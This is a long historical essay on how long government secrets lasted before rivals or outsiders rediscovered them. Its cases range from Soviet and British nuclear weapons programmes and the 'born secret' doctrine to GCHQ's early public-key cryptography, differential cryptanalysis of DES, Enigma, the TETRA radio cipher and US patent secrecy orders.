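During its monopoly, the United States had fewer bombs than most people knew: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Carnegie Quarterly credits Fuchs with letting Moscow know how few there were. Stalin did not expect an imminent war, and he told his diplomats to show that nobody could intimidate them. He tried to keep the Soviet test of 29 August 1949 secret, but American scientists detected its fallout, and Truman announced it 25 days after the test.

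### The Smyth Report and the Pennsylvania seminar

The American government disclosed some of the secret itself when it published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wanted to satisfy the curiosity of physicists and journalists, and to show his own scientists how much they could safely say. The report revealed how large an industry the project had needed to produce its uranium and plutonium. Smyth left out nearly all the chemistry of plutonium and was deliberately vague about how the bomb worked. Soviet scientists used his report, along with stolen documents, to choose between possible routes to a bomb.

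That autumn five faculty members and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show how little the omissions protected. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) reconstructs their work from government files. They had spent the war on radar, so they had no atomic secrets to keep, and none was an expert in their chosen subject. William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group, and each member gave seminars based on pre-war papers and the Smyth Report. By early 1946 they had a book manuscript. One chapter gave a simplified outline of implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb. The method was still classified, and officials avoided even the word "implosion".

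William Hutchinson, who directed the Manhattan Project's declassification office, accused the group of having seen secret reports. Stephens answered that the word was in the dictionary. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, suspected that bright young physicists could try out guesses on friends from Los Alamos and learn from their reactions which were right. Wellerstein reports no proof of this, but the possibility is a fair objection to treating the seminar as a clear case of independent rediscovery. The group had also only outlined a method, which is much less than engineering a working bomb.

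Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that the government could not ask the authors to delete particular sentences without telling them what they had got right, so he advised making no comment. Groves insisted on a cut, and the authors agreed. By then they had sent out thirty or forty copies of the manuscript and notes, and their publisher had lost the list of recipients. The book came out late in 1948 without the passage. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of the type the passage had described.

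### The Nth Country Experiment

Nearly twenty years later the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, a second American weapons centre, ran a stricter version of the same test. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the parts of the record that the government will release. In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that could give a small country some influence in its foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified literature. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them clues through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", the kind of leak Parsons had worried about.

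They finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted it to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The laboratory withheld the result until they had finished briefing officials on the experiment. James Frank, the weapons designer who had overseen it, then told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They could have finished sooner, but they had picked the harder of the two wartime bomb types, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

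Frank did not think that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had two decades of published research and knew that a bomb was possible, advantages the Los Alamos scientists had lacked. They noted places in the open literature where secrets might have leaked. Above all, they only had to produce a design. According to an appendix, a reactor and processing plants to supply the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred staff and $10 million a year. The three physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

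### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb releases energy by fusing light atomic nuclei, and it needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Edward Teller had been working on one version, called the Super, since 1942. Fuchs attended a secret conference on it at Los Alamos in April 1946 and passed its contents to Moscow in 1948. In 1950 American calculations showed that the Super would not work. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote up a different design, now called Teller-Ulam or two-stage. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 in an explosion code-named Mike.

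Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 memorandum that if the Soviets had relied on Fuchs's information, they must have failed as the Americans had. He was largely right. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet physicists kept trying to make the Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, work until early 1954, more than three years after American calculations had ruled it out. Fuchs had passed on one idea that later became central to the two-stage design, but nobody in either country saw its importance until 1951, so having it did not show the Soviets how to build a working hydrogen bomb.

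Soviet leaders unintentionally tested the value of the stolen material when they gave it to a team under Yakov Zeldovich and withheld it from another under Igor Tamm. Tamm's team produced the first design that worked, a weapon nicknamed the layer cake, which Tamm's student Andrei Sakharov had devised. In August 1953 it exploded with the force of almost half a megaton of TNT (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). However, it could not be scaled up without limit as a two-stage weapon could, and an American panel under Bethe decided from the fallout that it was not a true hydrogen bomb.

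Sakharov and Zeldovich found the two-stage idea in early 1954 and tested it on 22 November 1955. Historians have disagreed about whether they found it unaided. Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Americans had given the secret away in the fallout from Mike, which carried traces of the conditions inside the bomb. Bethe thought this probable but said he could not prove it. Later evidence from Russia suggests that the idea did not come from fallout. The Soviet physicist German Goncharov, working from presidential archives, found that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. If they had extracted the design from the fallout, they would also have known that the Americans had the same idea. But in a November 1955 letter cited by Holloway, the project's leaders told the Communist Party leadership that they did not know this, though they thought so because of the size of the American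 explosions.

This evidence is limited because foreign scholars cannot consult those archives, and because Soviet scientists and intelligence officers have quarrelled bitterly over who deserves the credit. In 2008 two former American weapons scientists, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, argued instead that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the idea. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that historians found their case sketchy but worth investigating. For now the evidence better supports independent rediscovery, helped somewhat by signs that the Americans were pursuing the bomb. Beria had ignored a recommendation for a hydrogen bomb since the summer of 1949, but he acted when Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950. Stalin signed the orders within a month.

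Britain does seem to have got the idea from fallout. Bethe said the British told him in 1960 that they had found it in debris from the Soviet test of 1955. The United States had supplied the debris because it wanted a second opinion.

### "Born secret" and *The Progressive*

The "born secret" rule is one reading of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which called the information it covered Restricted Data. Congress did not specify whether that included ideas private citizens worked out for themselves. *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021) quotes Wellerstein, who says only that the wording could be read to include them. Under that reading, a physicist could have no right to tell anyone about an idea of their own. The officials behind the Nth Country Experiment took this seriously enough to give the three physicists security clearances before they began, since whatever they derived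 from library books would be secret by law.

Officials applied the rule outside the laboratories too. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company, applied for three patents on using lasers for fusion power. The commission told him that his work was classified. According to Bernstein, weapons scientists had already had the same ideas but had kept them secret, so Brueckner could argue that he might have been first.

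No court has decided whether the rule is valid. The closest a court came was in 1979, when Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, wrote an article on the two-stage design for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had pieced the design together from encyclopedia articles and conversations with physicists. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets, declared the article Restricted Data and won a temporary injunction. The appeal judges doubted that anything derived from readily available information could be secret. The government dropped the case before they could rule, after it came out that the crucial information had already been declassified by mistake. The magazine printed the article that November, and in September 1980 the department officially declassified the basic principle.

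The two bombs' secrets therefore had quite different lives after the first rival obtained them.

| How the secret ended | Plutonium bomb, first tested July 1945 | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, conceived March 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals the design | June 1945, from Fuchs: a month before the test | No proven case |
| An outsider works out the idea | By early 1946, Pennsylvania: about 6 months | Early 1954, Sakharov and Zeldovich: 3 years |
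| A rival tests a bomb | August 1949: 4 years | November 1955: nearly 5 years |
| The public can read the central idea | 1951: about 6 years | November 1979: 28 years |
| The government declassifies it | 1951: about 6 years | September 1980: 29 years |

The American government released the central idea of the plutonium bomb in 1951 to use as evidence in the espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. By then the Soviet Union, its main adversary, had already tested a copy. The Soviets also had the hydrogen bomb secret for the last quarter of a century that the United States kept it from the public and smaller countries.

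Some of the longest-kept atomic secrets concerned medical experiments, not physics that a rival could rediscover. In the 1940s American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium, without their knowledge or consent, to see how quickly the body got rid of it. The Atomic Energy Commission had stretched its classification rules to cover information that might embarrass it. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary from 1993, declassified information about the experiments more than forty years after they took place.

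### Fusion research and the Geneva conferences

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also spent most of the 1950s working separately and in secret on controlled fusion as a source of power. In April 1956 Kurchatov lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, on Soviet work in areas that Western governments still classified. When Bernstein arrived at Los Alamos as a young physicist the following year, he needed a security clearance to attend a fusion seminar. All three countries presented their research at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. Their work turned out to be similar, though Bernstein thinks the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way round. Secrecy had given none of the countries much of a lead, and it had kept each from using the others' results.

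The same thing had happened with fission at an earlier Geneva conference, in August 1955. Several governments released measurements of how neutrons interact with uranium and plutonium, which their laboratories had made in secret, and the figures largely agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence that the laboratories worked independently, because Britain and America had pooled their work during the war and the Soviets had spied on both. But any competent laboratory that measures the same neutron interaction will get the same result, so classifying the measurement can delay rivals at most by the time they need to repeat it.

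### Was there a secret at all?

In 1945 many Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was no secret to keep, because Soviet physicists could discover whatever American ones had. Wellerstein's history supports a more careful version of this claim, that the bomb had no single secret. A country had to master many facts and techniques, and it also needed ore, factories and experienced people. Ord (2022) likewise breaks the wartime project down into a web of prerequisites, some of which could be met in several ways while others had no substitute. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wanted controls that focused more on nuclear materials than on knowledge, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. When Frank presented the Nth Country results, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to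 transfer.

Gordin notes that no country has built an atomic bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. More of the information was public every year, so this suggests that information was not the main obstacle. But later entrants were mostly poorer or in less of a hurry, so this comparison alone proves little. Britain is a better test. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and took home much of what they had learned, but Britain still needed nearly six years to get from the government's decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. The Soviets, who had a far larger workforce and stolen designs, took four years from Stalin's decree.

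Wellerstein's argument applies less well to the hydrogen bomb. Any country attempting one already had an atomic bomb, and therefore a supply of nuclear material and an industry to handle it, so ideas should have mattered more relative to materials than they did for the atomic bomb.

| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage test | Years between the two | Years from the American idea to the two-stage test |
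|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 17.4 |

France began more than four years before China but finished fourteen months after it. It also took longer over this step than the Americans had, even though it knew from the start that such a bomb was possible. Bethe suggested one reason was that the French collected fallout on the ground, which was less informative than samples from the air, and the United States gave them none. He called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution". Differences in political priority and in nuclear materials could account for part of the gap, but the idea itself probably mattered too. Pierre Billaud, who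 had worked on the French bomb, and Venance Journé reported in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 2008 that in September 1967 the British weapons scientist William Cook passed France information confirming the right design. France tested its bomb eleven months later. Lacking such a short idea, or being unsure of it, could plausibly have delayed a capable country by several years.

Controls on materials have also been weakened by people who knew how to make the materials. At the end of the war the Soviets captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, and had him design centrifuges to enrich uranium. He started with almost no knowledge of the subject but produced a far more efficient machine than an American wartime project, which had failed to deliver a useful amount of enriched uranium. The Soviets released him in 1956. The following year he went to a meeting in the Netherlands, realised that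 his design was better than anything on show, and took it into Western industry. Bernstein writes that Iran's enrichment centrifuges are modified versions of Zippe's design.

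## How long did secret cryptography stay ahead of open research?

British government cryptographers discovered public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, three to five years before academics did. IBM and the American government were at least sixteen years ahead of academics on differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers. Academics made both discoveries without spies or leaks. The Allies' breaking of Enigma, Germany's cipher machine in the Second World War, stayed out of the history books for about forty years, although thousands of people had worked on it.

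### The key distribution problem

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number or setting that the recipient needs to unscramble it. Until the 1970s the two sides had to share a key before they could communicate, and anyone who intercepted it could read their messages. Banks sent dispatch riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, and the American government moved tons of keys around the world every day, according to The Sunday Telegraph's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Distributing keys was much harder in large networks, since giving every pair among 1,000 users its own key meant delivering 499,500 keys.

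James Ellis worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protects British government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, including him, thought two people obviously could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He changed his mind after reading an October 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting a telephone line. In the scheme it described, the recipient plays noise down the line while the sender speaks. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the recipient knows the noise and can subtract it. The sender needs no key, because the recipient does part of the encrypting.

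One night in bed Ellis wondered whether digital encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that it could in principle. His January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, describes three enormous tables, none of them secret. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry, z. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table to find the message. An eavesdropper who has all three tables and sees both x and z, but doesn't know k, has to search through every possible message, about 2¹⁰⁰ of them if the message is 100 bits long.

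Nobody could build such tables, so to make the idea practical, GCHQ needed a mathematical function that anyone could compute but only someone who knew k could reverse.

### Cocks, Williamson and their numbers

GCHQ's mathematicians looked for such a function for almost four years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks heard about the problem from his mentor and worked out the basis of a solution that night. He had left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford and had been at GCHQ for about six weeks. He told Chalkdust that being new had helped, because he did not realise how many people had already tried (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*).

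His method relies on the fact that multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose the recipient chooses 5 and 7 and sends out their product, n = 35. To encrypt the message 2, the sender raises it to the power 35, divides by 35 and keeps the remainder. 2³⁵ is 34,359,738,368, so the sender transmits the remainder, 18.

The recipient subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 4 × 6 = 24. The decryption exponent is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 35 and then divided by 24. Here it is 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1. Raising 18 to the power 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. This works because encryption and decryption together raise 2 to the power 385. Any number that shares no factor with 35 except 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the power 24 and divided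 by 35. The same is true for the power 384, which is 16 × 24, so raising 2 to the power 385 leaves a remainder of 2.

An eavesdropper who knows 35 but not its factors cannot find 24, and so cannot find 11. Anyone can factor 35, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes on an ordinary computer when each prime has several hundred digits. Cocks set out the method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973, with a shortcut that lets the recipient decrypt using each prime separately.

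RSA, which three MIT researchers published in 1977, is a more general version. The sender raises the message to a power e, which can be any number that shares no factor with the one that was 24 in the example above. Cocks's scheme is the special case in which e equals n. Choosing a small e makes encryption much faster. With n = 35, the recipient could choose e = 5, and the sender would compute 2⁵ = 32 instead of 2³⁵.

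Two months later, Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed another scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dated 21 January 1974. The sender encrypts the message, and the recipient encrypts it again. The sender then removes the first layer of encryption, and the recipient removes the second. Each message takes three transmissions.

Williamson later found a simpler method, now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides create a shared key instead of sending a message. Suppose they publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One side secretly picks 6, computes 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same calculation with it and sends 19. The first side then raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. With large numbers, nobody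 knows an efficient way for an eavesdropper to work out the secret powers from the remainders that were sent.

For this method, Ellis cites Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976, though writers often date the method to 1974. According to Ellis, Williamson wrote it up much later than he thought of it, so the method dates from some time between the two papers.

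### The academics catch up

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen. One person sends out, say, a million puzzles, each containing a different key and label and each taking a minute to solve. The other picks one at random, solves it and announces the label, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper does not know which puzzle contains that label and must solve half a million of them on average, which takes nearly a year. Merkle submitted a paper in 1975, but the journal did not print it until April 1978.

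Very little modern work on cryptography was public when Whitfield Diffie travelled around the United States to talk to anyone who knew about the subject. He met Martin Hellman at Stanford in September 1974. UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), which reprints two newspaper articles from 1997, describes how a Berkeley student mentioned Merkle's problem to Diffie. Diffie persuaded the student that it was impossible, then went back to thinking about it. He later said that he would probably never have made his discovery without that conversation. He learned from it that somebody thought the problem worth attempting, but nothing about Merkle's method.

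Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea of public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976. In a classified paper that July, Ellis wrote that the pair had little idea how to make it work. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* reports that they had a practical method about a month later. On 15 October, Andrew Arenth of the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's counterpart, wrote a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". Diffie and Hellman published their method in November in "New Directions in Cryptography". Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in an MIT memorandum of 4 April 1977, and *Scientific American* described it that August.

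| Finding | When GCHQ had it | When an outsider had it | Exclusive period | Time until GCHQ's admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970, Ellis | Autumn 1974, Merkle | Nearly 5 years | 28 years |
| A method using the product of two primes | November 1973, Cocks | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | Nearly 3½ years | 24 years |
| Key exchange using powers | Between January 1974 and August 1976, Williamson | By November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | Less than 3 years | 21 to 24 years |

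The NSA may also have had a lead. Admiral Bobby Inman, its director in the early 1980s, said the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, notes that nobody has substantiated this, and GCHQ probably shared its ideas with the Americans anyway.

### Why GCHQ did little with the idea

Ellis had wanted to save the cost of distributing keys, but GCHQ decided that his alternative would be more expensive. Cocks thinks GCHQ was right at the time, because the method would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key. He also wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that the method was secure. He recognised that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either, but said he needed help from someone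 who knew more number theory. Campbell observes that an academic in his position could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

The NSA was unenthusiastic for years after the idea became public. In a classified history from July 1981, it complained that a single transmission error would make a whole message unreadable, that keys would need about 1,000 bits, and that an impostor could supply a false key and pose as anyone. The last objection was sound, and modern systems address it with certificates, in which a trusted organisation vouches that a key belongs to a particular person or website.

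In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that the British never understood the significance of their discovery. Armies pass keys down the chain of command and rarely need to communicate securely with strangers, whereas businesses do so constantly. Ellis's 1970 report mentions setting keys remotely as a profitable use, so Schneier goes too far when he says that the British did not see public-key encryption as an answer to the key distribution problem. He makes a stronger point about digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key. Diffie and Hellman proposed them, and Schneier says that the idea did not occur to the British.

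Digital signatures turned out to have military uses. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of equipment for monitoring arms treaties first read about them in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, devices using RSA were in place around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Campbell quotes Schneier asking whether British secrecy delayed the end of the Cold War. Such a delay seems unlikely, because the academics published within four years of Cocks, and computers in the early 1970s were too slow for most applications.

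### A late admission

By the 1980s the only secret left was that GCHQ had been first. Ellis wrote his history of the work in 1987. According to The Sunday Telegraph, GCHQ was about to publish when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, brought out his memoir *Spycatcher*, which embarrassed the government and made officials more cautious. CESG's explanation, which Gutmann posted to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), was that it had decided "on balance to keep the record internal" and then felt no urgency to release it. The two accounts are compatible, but CESG's does not mention Wright.

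Diffie had heard rumours, and in 1982 he visited Ellis in Cheltenham. They went to a pub, where Diffie suddenly asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption. According to Ellis's classified account, which Bomgardner quotes, he replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" But Diffie told a reporter in 1997 that within an hour of meeting him Ellis had said, "You did much more with this than we did." Ellis's account was a memo to his employers, so he had a good reason to leave that remark out if he made it.

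CESG released Ellis's history on 16 December 1997, after his death on 25 November. Cocks was due to speak at a conference on 18 December, and his employers expected awkward questions about his earlier work. Schneier first gave the release date as 1 December, but his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998) gives 16 December, which is also the date of Gutmann's post.

In 1999 the chair of the British Society for the History of Mathematics complained that historians could not rule out later alterations because CESG would not show them the original papers. GCHQ has since published Ellis's two reports from 1970, as The Aperiodical noted in *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Arenth's memorandum of October 1976 also refers to a top-secret paper by Williamson from 1974, which is good evidence that GCHQ did not invent its claim to priority afterwards.

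### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed and the American government adopted in January 1977 for unclassified data. It encrypts 64 bits at a time, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of scrambling. Drawing on declassified documents, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman campaigned against the short key. DES also relies on eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, in which academics found patterns unlikely to have arisen by chance. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables, so some critics suspected a hidden weakness.

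IBM had in fact chosen them to resist differential cryptanalysis. This attack tracks the difference between two messages as the cipher scrambles both with the same key. The difference is a string of bits, with a 1 wherever the messages disagree and a 0 wherever they agree. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference stays the same. Rearranging the bits moves the difference predictably, so the attacker can follow it through both steps without knowing the key.

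The S-boxes are the obstacle because the same input difference can produce several output differences, but these are not all equally likely. Each S-box turns six bits into four, so there are 64 possible inputs and 16 possible output differences. If these were spread evenly, each output difference would occur for 4 of the 64 inputs. In the first DES S-box, an input difference of 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for 16 inputs and never produces 0000.

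The attacker works out a likely path for the difference through nearly all the rounds, then gets the victim to encrypt a huge number of message pairs that start with that difference. A few pairs will follow the path. The attacker guesses part of the last round's key, uses it to undo that round, and counts how often the predicted difference appears. The correct guess produces it more often than the wrong ones.

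Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented the technique in 1990. Their first version was faster than trying every key only if DES had fifteen rounds or fewer, but in 1992 they extended it to all sixteen. The extended attack uses a two-round pattern that holds about once in 234 attempts and has to hold six times in a row, which happens about once in 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) attempts. The attacker therefore needs about that many messages of their own choosing, all encrypted with one key. The messages alone would fill about 1,100 terabytes. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes more computation but only a message or two, so it was the more practical attack. Biham and Shamir needed only about two thousand chosen messages to break the eight-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987 whose designers had apparently not known about the technique.

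In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, confirmed that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed the technique and weakened the American advantage in cryptography. IBM was therefore about sixteen years ahead of open researchers, and it admitted this after twenty years. The NSA's lead may have been longer, since nobody outside the agency knows when it learned of the technique.

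This lead was several times longer than GCHQ's, perhaps partly because IBM had strengthened the most obvious cipher for academics to practise on. Far more people also needed a way to exchange keys than needed a new way to attack ciphers. In 1993, however, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that IBM's designers had probably not anticipated, since the S-boxes give little special protection against it. It needs only about 2⁴³ messages, which the attacker does not have to choose.

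The NSA had another reason for silence. Its 1981 history told staff that the agency was not breaking DES, but that they should not tell outsiders whether it could. A "no" would reveal a limit to the agency's abilities and a "yes" would reveal a minimum, and either would help other governments judge the strength of their own ciphers.

### The NSA and the universities

The NSA considered Diffie and Hellman's technique classified, although it accepted that they had found it without access to secret material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, to warn that the society and its authors could be prosecuted under arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research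 with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

Hellman and two students, Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present their work at a symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman in court, but could not pay his fine or go to prison for him. He advised against letting the students speak, since they were not university employees. On 10 October the students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action. By then the RSA team had offered copies of its report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people had asked for one. The NSA had reviewed the proposal for the grant that funded RSA, but according to an internal history it was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

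The government also imposed secrecy orders on patent applications, a power with wartime origins. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee. About six months later he learned that the device was under a secrecy order and that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison for discussing it. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted the order in June 1978.

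A secrecy order on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle lasted until October. Two NSA directorates had thought the order unnecessary, and one official pointed out that the techniques were already well known. But Inman chose to "err on the side of national security", according to a passage of the agency's history that a reader quotes in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

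Inman then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act but found no support in Congress or the Carter administration. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group, which proposed that authors could send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. Neither authors nor journals would have to follow the NSA's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein warned against assuming that other sciences could copy the scheme, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than a hundred papers a year.

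Inman later said that the arrangement lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. A law-review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, had already called it a failure. Merkle was working at Xerox by 1989, when the NSA asked the company to restrict his paper on fast encryption. John Gilmore, a computer consultant, obtained the paper and sent it to more than 8,000 sites, as Markoff reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (1989).

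None of these efforts is known to have kept an important cryptographic idea from the public for long. The NSA had more success when it influenced research funding and technical standards. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency lost less foreign intelligence from publication than he had expected, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption at first.

### Why the Enigma secret lasted longer

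Marian Rejewski, a Polish mathematician, worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine in December 1932, with the help of documents a German official had sold to the French. The Poles shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Its intelligence, known as Ultra, went to Allied commanders around the world.

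British officers deliberately gave the Germans other explanations for Allied successes, for example by sending a reconnaissance plane over a convoy whose position they already knew. The German navy investigated its losses several times and each time decided that Enigma was secure. The Soviet Union learned the secret from John Cairncross, its spy at Bletchley, who passed on decrypted messages in 1942 and 1943, but it had no reason to tell Germany or the public.

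Books in Poland and France revealed parts of the Enigma story in 1967 and 1973. Most English-speaking readers first learned of it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*. That was 42 years after Rejewski's breakthrough. According to an NSA account of its declassification programme, the book increased public demand for wartime records just as new American rules made them easier to obtain. Alan Turing, the best known of the codebreakers, had died twenty years earlier without public recognition.

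GCHQ staff kept public-key encryption secret for at least 24 years, but Diffie and Hellman invented it anyway. Outsiders also rediscover codebreaking methods. Charles Babbage privately broke the Vigenère cipher, long thought unbreakable, in the 1850s, and a Prussian officer published a solution in 1863. A mathematician in 1950 could likewise have shown how to break Enigma, but nobody could deduce by mathematics that Britain had been reading Hitler's orders in 1942. Outsiders could learn that only from documents or from people who knew. Those people had signed the Official Secrets Act and had no rival who might publish first. The British government also had a motive to keep them silent after the war, because other countries still used similar machines.

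Some cryptographic secrets may have lasted even longer. In 1981 the NSA wrote that more than thirty years of research had turned up practically no unclassified Soviet statement about how the Soviet Union protected its communications.

### A secret cipher in a police radio

TETRA is a European radio standard from 1995 that police forces, railways and power companies use in more than a hundred countries. The standards body, ETSI, gave its encryption algorithms only to manufacturers that agreed to keep them secret. Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, bought a TETRA radio, extracted the algorithms and announced their findings in July 2023. They found that one algorithm, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer could try in about a minute.

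The algorithms had stayed out of public view for 28 years, but an intelligence agency may have extracted them much earlier and kept quiet. In a 2006 American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published, an Italian manufacturer had already described the encryption in TETRA radios it hoped to sell to Iran as weaker than 40 bits. Until Midnight Blue's announcement, most TEA1 customers had no way of knowing that their 80-bit keys gave them only 32 bits of protection. ETSI decided in November 2023 to publish the algorithms.

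## What did secrecy orders on inventions and defence research achieve, and at what cost?

During the Second World War the US government ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 patent applications, and lifted most of the orders in November 1945. The economist Daniel Gross found that the new technology stayed largely out of print until then, but long secrecy held back later inventions and kept some products off the market. American military researchers later kept laser guide stars, a technique for sharpening telescope images, secret for ten years, although two French astronomers published the same idea four years into that period.

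### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description that would let a skilled person make the invention. An enemy could also use that description. Szilard asked the British government to keep his chain-reaction patent secret, but a secrecy order applies whether or not the inventor wants it.

In the United States, the Patent Office screens every application for sensitive subjects and sends those that may contain them to a defence agency. If the agency's head decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to the government's Federal Register (2025). It then withholds the patent, and nobody who knows about the invention may disclose it. Offenders can lose their patent rights, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and go to prison for two years.

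A peacetime order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce but are unlikely to succeed, partly because they may not know why the government chose their application. Davida, the Milwaukee computer scientist, got his order lifted only after public protest.

Inventors can also claim compensation, though in 1980 a congressional committee called this right "more illusory than real". The agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* points out that inventors have to prove they lost sales or investors, even though the order forbids them to show the invention to potential buyers or investors. When an inventor named Constant claimed for lost financing and licences,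 the court rejected the claim because the evidence was speculative.

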